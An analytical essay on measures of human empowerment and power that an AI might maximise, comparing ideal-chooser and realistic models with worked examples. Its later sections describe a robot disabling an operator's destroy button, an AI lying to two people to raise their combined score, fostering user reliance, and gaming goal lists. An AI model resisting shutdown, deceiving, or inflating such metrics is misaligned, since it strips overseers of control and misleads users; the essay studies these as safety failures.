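Empowerment is at the top because it is a maximum over all the ways she could behave, and her real behaviour is one of them. Goal revelation can't exceed the information from her actions because her goal affects the world only through what she does. The lowest term, B, depends on how often she succeeds. If she usually gets what she wants, an onlooker can usually guess her goal from what happened, so events must carry at least a certain amount of information about it. For N equally likely goals, no two of which can be satisfied together, and an average failure rate of ε, this minimum is

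$$B = \log_2 N - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(N-1)$$

where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. (This is the version for ζ = 1, and B is 0 if she does no better than guessing.)

Suppose each button in the two-button lift works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. A person who wants one of the two floors gets there 90% of the time, so B is 0.53 bits. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because an onlooker learns her goal whenever the lift moves. With the wires swapped, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but B falls to 0.

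A person must therefore have substantial empowerment to reliably attain her goals, but she may have a lot of it and still attain none of them.

The chain held in all 50,000 random states that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated, and B averaged 0.274 bits, a little over half of the average goal revelation. The simulated people always took the best action for their goal, so goal revelation equaled the information from their actions and agreed with empowerment on the best of 50 states in the same 57.8% of cases. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so this is much more agreement than chance would give, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

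So the two measures were fairly similar in this simulation, but the set-up favoured agreement because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was miswired. If an AI designs what people interact with and maximises empowerment, it will look for something like the switchboard rather than choose from random designs.

A more realistic chooser is therefore not enough to make empowerment safe. If the calculation uses the person's own beliefs and she knows exactly what the switches do, the board still scores 9 bits. Using her actual behaviour solves the problem with the switchboard but not the one with the swapped wires.

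Including goals isn't enough either, unless they are goals that people might really have. Suppose every state counts as a goal, which is one option Heitzig and Potham suggest. Within three steps, a perfectly competent person can set the seven switches in 64 ways, but a robot that helps her gives her only five possible locations, her starting point and the four rooms she might want to reach. Ignoring delays, her individual power is 6 bits with the board and 2.3 bits with the robot's help. POWER has the same problem if every state gets a random reward, with values of 0.99 for the board and 0.83 for the help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn that an AI that maximises goal attainment can game the choice of which goals count.

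Even with a sensible list of goals, the guarantee holds for the real person only as far as the AI's model of them is accurate. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. If an AI overestimated how quickly people find things out, it would again count the secret keypad code as a usable option.

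## When is the ideal chooser the safer assumption?

An AI that scores what an ideal chooser could do needs a model of the world but not of the person. It can't underrate her ability, because it never estimates it. It also has no reason to take an option away for her own good, because an extra option can't lower the best result available to her. An AI that uses a realistic measure, such as individual power or suboptimal POWER, could underrate her or have a reason to remove options for her own good.

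### Options that nobody has discovered yet

Suppose the visitor may save her one try at the safe for later, and a robot could earn a little money by selling the safe and its contents for scrap. She doesn't know the code, so the sale would lower her individual power by only 0.00000001 bits, and a robot that weighed this loss against the money would sell. If she found the code in an old letter a month later, she couldn't use it. The sale would also lower her empowerment by one bit and her POWER from 2/3 to 1/2, so a robot that protected either score would keep the safe.

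A realistic measure can avoid this mistake if its model includes learning. Let p be the chance that she finds the code on any given day, and γ the discount factor per day. If she wants the safe open and opens it as soon as she finds the code, her capability is

$$C = \sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t}\,p(1-p)^{t-1} = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With ζ = 2, her individual power over the safe is then log₂(1 + C²):

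| Chance of finding the code each day | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (27 years on average) | 0.0001 bits | 0.01 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 1% (100 days on average) | 0.32 bits | 0.87 bits | 0.99 bits |

A long horizon therefore solves the problem if the AI has a fair estimate of p. But at γ = 0.99, a goal attained a year from now counts for less than 3% of the same goal attained today, so slow discoveries count for very little. Heitzig and Potham's AI also adds up people's power at later times, using a separate discount factor, so it could count the bit she will have once she finds the code, even if she is impatient herself.

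Estimating p is harder for discoveries than for lost letters, because nobody has a record of how often people find things no one has found before. The preference for reliability also gives unlikely discoveries little weight. Suppose a building contains a hundred things that each have a 1% chance of ever becoming useful to her, so on average one of them will. With ζ = 2, the formula squares each chance, so all hundred together raise her individual power from 0 to only 0.014 bits, compared with 1 bit if ζ = 1.

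The robot's own plans also affect p. If the robot knows the code, her chance of learning it depends mostly on whether the robot will tell her, and individual power assumes that the robot follows its own policy. A robot that maximised her individual power would tell her, but one that only had to avoid lowering it could plan to stay silent, conclude that the safe is worthless to her, and sell it.

Assuming an ideal chooser protects only the options that the AI's model contains. If neither the AI nor anyone else knows that a plant yields a useful drug, the drug is missing from every score. The assumption therefore helps most when the AI knows more than people do and has no other reason to share what it knows.

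### When the model of the person is wrong

The example of an AI that chooses how many options to offer shows the effect of a wrong estimate. One person is 15 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any given wrong one, and another is 100 times as likely. With ζ = 2, the best menu has 14 options for the first person and 99 for the second. An AI that assumed an ideal chooser would offer every option it had, say 1,000. For each menu, the table shows each person's individual power and how often she gets what she wants.

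| | 14 options | 99 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable person (15 to 1) | 54%, 2.0 bits | 13%, 0.8 bits | 1.5%, −2.2 bits |
| More reliable person (100 to 1) | 88%, 3.5 bits | 51%, 4.7 bits | 9%, 3.0 bits |

If the AI mistakes the more reliable person for the less reliable one, it withholds 85 options and costs her 1.2 bits. The opposite mistake also costs 1.2 bits. In general, if the best menu has k* options and the AI offers k, the loss at ζ = 2 is

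$$\log_2\frac{(k+k^{*})^2}{4\,k\,k^{*}}$$

which stays the same if k and k* trade places. So this model gives no reason to err on either side. In practice, though, people can complain about a menu that is too long, whereas someone who never sees the other 85 options may not know that she has lost anything. That is a reason to prefer overrating people slightly when nobody has tested the model. It isn't a reason to assume an ideal chooser, since the 1,000-option menu is worse than the 14-option menu for both people.

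Errors in a human model may also be biased towards what is convenient for the AI, a danger Heitzig and Potham call "wishful thinking". For example, an AI could raise its estimate of an operator's power by labelling her switches, or by coming to predict that she remembers what they do. The second takes less work but doesn't help her. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to try to break the approach. They also have the AI favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one, partly because a model error can make a harmful action look empowering.

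These errors also affect formal guarantees. In the two-button lift, a 90% success rate guaranteed that events reveal at least 0.53 bits about a person's goal. If the 90% comes from an AI's model and she really succeeds only 60% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.03 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who proved the guarantee, suggest refining the model through interaction and bounding its error. If designers knew that the model overstated her success by at most ten percentage points, they could still rely on at least 0.28 bits. The theorem's upper limit, empowerment, holds however she behaves, so only an error about the world can make it wrong.

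### Options that people might misuse

A realistic measure can give an AI a reason to withhold an option even when the option adds to a person's present power. Heitzig and Potham describe a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives a person one more thing she could do, but taking it would leave her unable to do almost anything else. Suppose she can reliably attain 100 other goals, and the AI discounts her later power by 1% per step. With the simplest settings, the AI gives her the pill only if it puts her chance of taking it below about one in a million per step. The threshold falls with the square of the number of goals she can attain, so the AI is more cautious about giving the pill to people who can attain more.

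Few people would object to an AI that withholds a coma pill, but the same reasoning applies to cars, loans and medicines. The AI would also have to estimate very small probabilities, and it would need hundreds of thousands of observations to tell a risk of one in a million from one in 100,000. An ideal chooser never takes the pill by mistake, so empowerment and POWER can't fall when the AI hands it over. Assuming an ideal chooser is therefore reckless with the pill, but it also keeps an AI from using human error to justify taking things away.

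This matters more when the option is a control over the AI. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. Each working button adds to the operator's power, because she might want to use it. But she can attain less without the robot's help, and destruction is permanent. The robot predicts that at each step she will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q. For most values of p and q, it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button.

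Suppose she can attain 100 goals with the robot and 90 without it, and the robot discounts by 1% per step. It then permits pausing if p is below about 1 in 11. If p is 1%, Heitzig and Potham's formulas imply that it permits destruction only if q is below about 1 in 1,200. (Their 2026 proof labels the 100 and 90 as bits, but the formulas work only if they are numbers of goals, as in the 2025 version.)

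Four assumptions produce this result:

- The robot takes for granted that it is helpful. If it believed that she could attain 90 goals with it and 100 without it, it would enable both buttons.
- Nobody can repair or replace a destroyed robot.
- The robot cares about her later power. If it counted only her present power, it would enable both buttons, since each adds a goal.
- She presses the buttons equally often whether the robot works well or badly.

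The last assumption is the least realistic, since people usually destroy a machine because something is wrong with it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the robot has a fault that leaves her with only 45 goals, and she would destroy the robot only if it had the fault, which would leave her with 90. With the simplest settings, the robot tries to minimise the average of 1 divided by the number of goals. Ignoring the small direct value of the button, this average is 0.95/100 + 0.05/45 = 0.0106 without the button and 0.95/100 + 0.05/90 = 0.0101 with it. The average is lower with the button, so the robot would leave it working.

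Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start working against people's power. They propose this to reduce dependence on the AI and protect people if it fails. This assumption could also give the AI a reason to keep the destroy button, if its model of people predicts that they press it more often when the AI is corrupted.

An AI that protected only the operator's present empowerment or POWER would have no reason to disable either button. This advantage of the ideal chooser is easy to lose. If the AI instead adds up her POWER over the future it expects, it has to predict whether she will press the buttons, and it again has a reason to stop her.

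### Teaching, persuading and deceiving

If a score depends on how a person acts, an AI can raise it by changing how she acts. This is often welcome. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills and give them information. They also note that if a person's reliability varies with circumstances, the AI has a reason to bring about those in which she chooses well. It might, for instance, wait until she is rested before asking her to decide.

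Individual power can distinguish teaching from one kind of manipulation because it scores each possible goal separately. If the robot teaches the visitor the code, the safe opens when she wants it open and stays shut when she doesn't, so her score rises. If a salesman gets every customer to buy the same insurance whatever they wanted, the outcome depends less on their goals, and their scores fall.

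But the score doesn't change if an AI changes the goals themselves. Suppose the visitor knows the code and the robot talks her out of ever wanting the safe open. She still has 1 bit, because she could open it if she wanted to. The measure doesn't directly reward the AI for doing this, but it doesn't penalize it either. Empowerment and POWER are also unaffected by such changes in goals.

Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has found a principled line between changing someone's goals by good counsel and by manipulation. One stopgap, from Max Harms, is to penalise the AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would be if it did nothing. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what people want, so the AI would have a reason to withhold them. Another idea is to make the AI indifferent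 to what people end up wanting. But an AI that explains something difficult has to care whether its listener understands, and Byrnes thinks beliefs and desires are too entangled for it to care about only one. A third approach compares an influence with what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering but doesn't know how to train an AI to do it.

Deception can also raise a realistic score. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which two fully rational people each decide whether to cooperate. Each attains her goal with probability 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/6 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. Each does best by doing the opposite of what she expects from the other, so if their beliefs about each other are correct, one cooperates and the other doesn't. But if the AI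 convinces each that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and the simplest weighting of the two people, this raises their combined power from −3.3 to −1.8 bits.

In the example, the AI has no honest option that works as well, such as helping the two make a binding agreement. Heitzig and Potham are also unsure whether such deception would be undesirable, since the AI would deceive people only when doing so increases their power overall.

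Assuming an ideal chooser doesn't remove the incentive to deceive. When both people have correct beliefs, the best available choice against the other's actual choice gives one person a 1/3 chance of success and the other certain success. After the lie, both cooperate, so each could succeed for certain by switching if the other still cooperated. Both ideal scores are then 1, although the two people can't both succeed for certain. An AI that maximised everyone's POWER would therefore tell the same lie. It might also make people as deferential as Tarsney's pizza eaters, who all have absolute power because nobody insists on anything. Assuming an ideal chooser removes only the incentive to change a person's behaviour in order to raise her own score.

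Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, keeps the ideal chooser but puts one human weakness into the environment. In each round, a person follows an AI's advice with probability ε and her own plan otherwise. Her power is the best result that any plan of hers can guarantee if the AI gives the worst possible advice. Her reliance on the AI then changes from round to round:

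$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Suppose ε starts at 0.1, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02. At first she can guarantee that she does what she planned in 90% of rounds. After ten rounds, she can guarantee it in only 37%, so a single check at launch would miss most of the loss.

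Oberman shows that an AI seeking a person's approval in each round has a reason to make her rely on it if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the AI's best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not fifteen. A fixed cap on ε limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, and resetting the AI's memory often enough removes the incentive. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, which is how most people would hope to use it.

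An AI might also change which goals count. If it can split one easy goal into 1,000 trivial variations, it can add about 10 bits to a person's individual power without helping her. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a companion manuscript, which does not appear to be public yet, will study this problem and propose a repair. Empowerment has no list of goals to manipulate, but an AI can inflate it by adding useless switches.

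### Using both figures

The ideal figure measures the power a person would have if they knew everything relevant and made no mistakes, and the realistic figure measures the power they actually have. A change may show up in only one of the two figures. The table gives individual power with ζ = 2, rounded to whole bits.

| What the robot does | Ideal figure | Realistic figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
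| Scraps a safe whose code she doesn't know | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Secretly changes a code she knows | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 |
| Tells her a code she doesn't know | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Adds 1,000 settings behind secret codes | 1 → 10 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 9 |

Turner and colleagues calculated both kinds of figure for the fork with hard-to-find states, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did so for their 50,000 random situations. These environments were invented, and nobody seems to have calculated both figures for real people using an AI system.

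The gap between the figures is a useful warning because it grows when a robot hides a control or adds useless ones. But it is a bad target, because the robot can close it just as completely by scrapping the safe as by revealing the code. The two figures also have to come from the same measure. Empowerment can exceed the information that people's actions carry even when they make no mistakes, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that this gap isn't a deficiency in how people behave. Their paper doesn't suggest it, but comparing POWER with suboptimal POWER, or individual power under two human models, would isolate the effect of human limits.

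A stricter rule, also new, would forbid an AI from lowering either figure. It would block the first two actions in the table but allow the third and fourth. Because it allows the fourth, a robot could use the nine extra bits to offset the loss of the safe. To prevent this, the rule would have to check each goal separately, as Turner's non-obstruction test does for the realistic figure.

Such a rule may be too strict, since almost anything an AI does uses up something that somebody could have wanted. Heitzig and Potham warn that even a ban on lowering their own measure may be impossible to satisfy. They propose a softer rule that permits an action if it leaves people with at least as much expected long-term power as they would have if the present level lasted. They haven't tested this rule, and it uses only the realistic figure. A designer could add a limit on the ideal figure that applies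 only to irreversible actions. The robot could then rearrange the visitor's cupboards without protecting every possible use of them, but would need her permission to scrap the safe.

Tests with real users, like the food-stamp experiment, can show whether an option works in practice. For AI systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that designers could calculate from records of use. It needs the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they were pursuing, P, and the average number of goals that a session satisfies, K, out of N possible ones. The users' goals are equally likely in the model, and events then reveal at least this much about them:

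$$P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

With 20 possible goals, two of them satisfied in an average session and a success rate of 70%, the result is 1.49 bits. At a success rate of 40%, the result drops to 0.45 bits, which could alert designers that users are losing power. Designers would also have to check that P is above K/N, because the formula gives a positive number even when users fail more often than chance would predict. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that designers should use the statistic only for monitoring, since training an AI on it would corrupt the measurement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues haven't applied it to a deployed system.

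Records of assisted work can't show what people could do alone. A design proposal, *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), recommends periodically testing people's critical abilities without assistance, because good results with an AI's help can hide dependence on it. Repeated tests would also fill a gap in Oberman's model, which always uses people's initial unaided ability as the baseline, even though unaided skill fades with disuse. But nobody can test whether people can use an option they haven't discovered. Until they discover it, the figure calculated for an ideal chooser is the better safeguard against an AI that would destroy that option.
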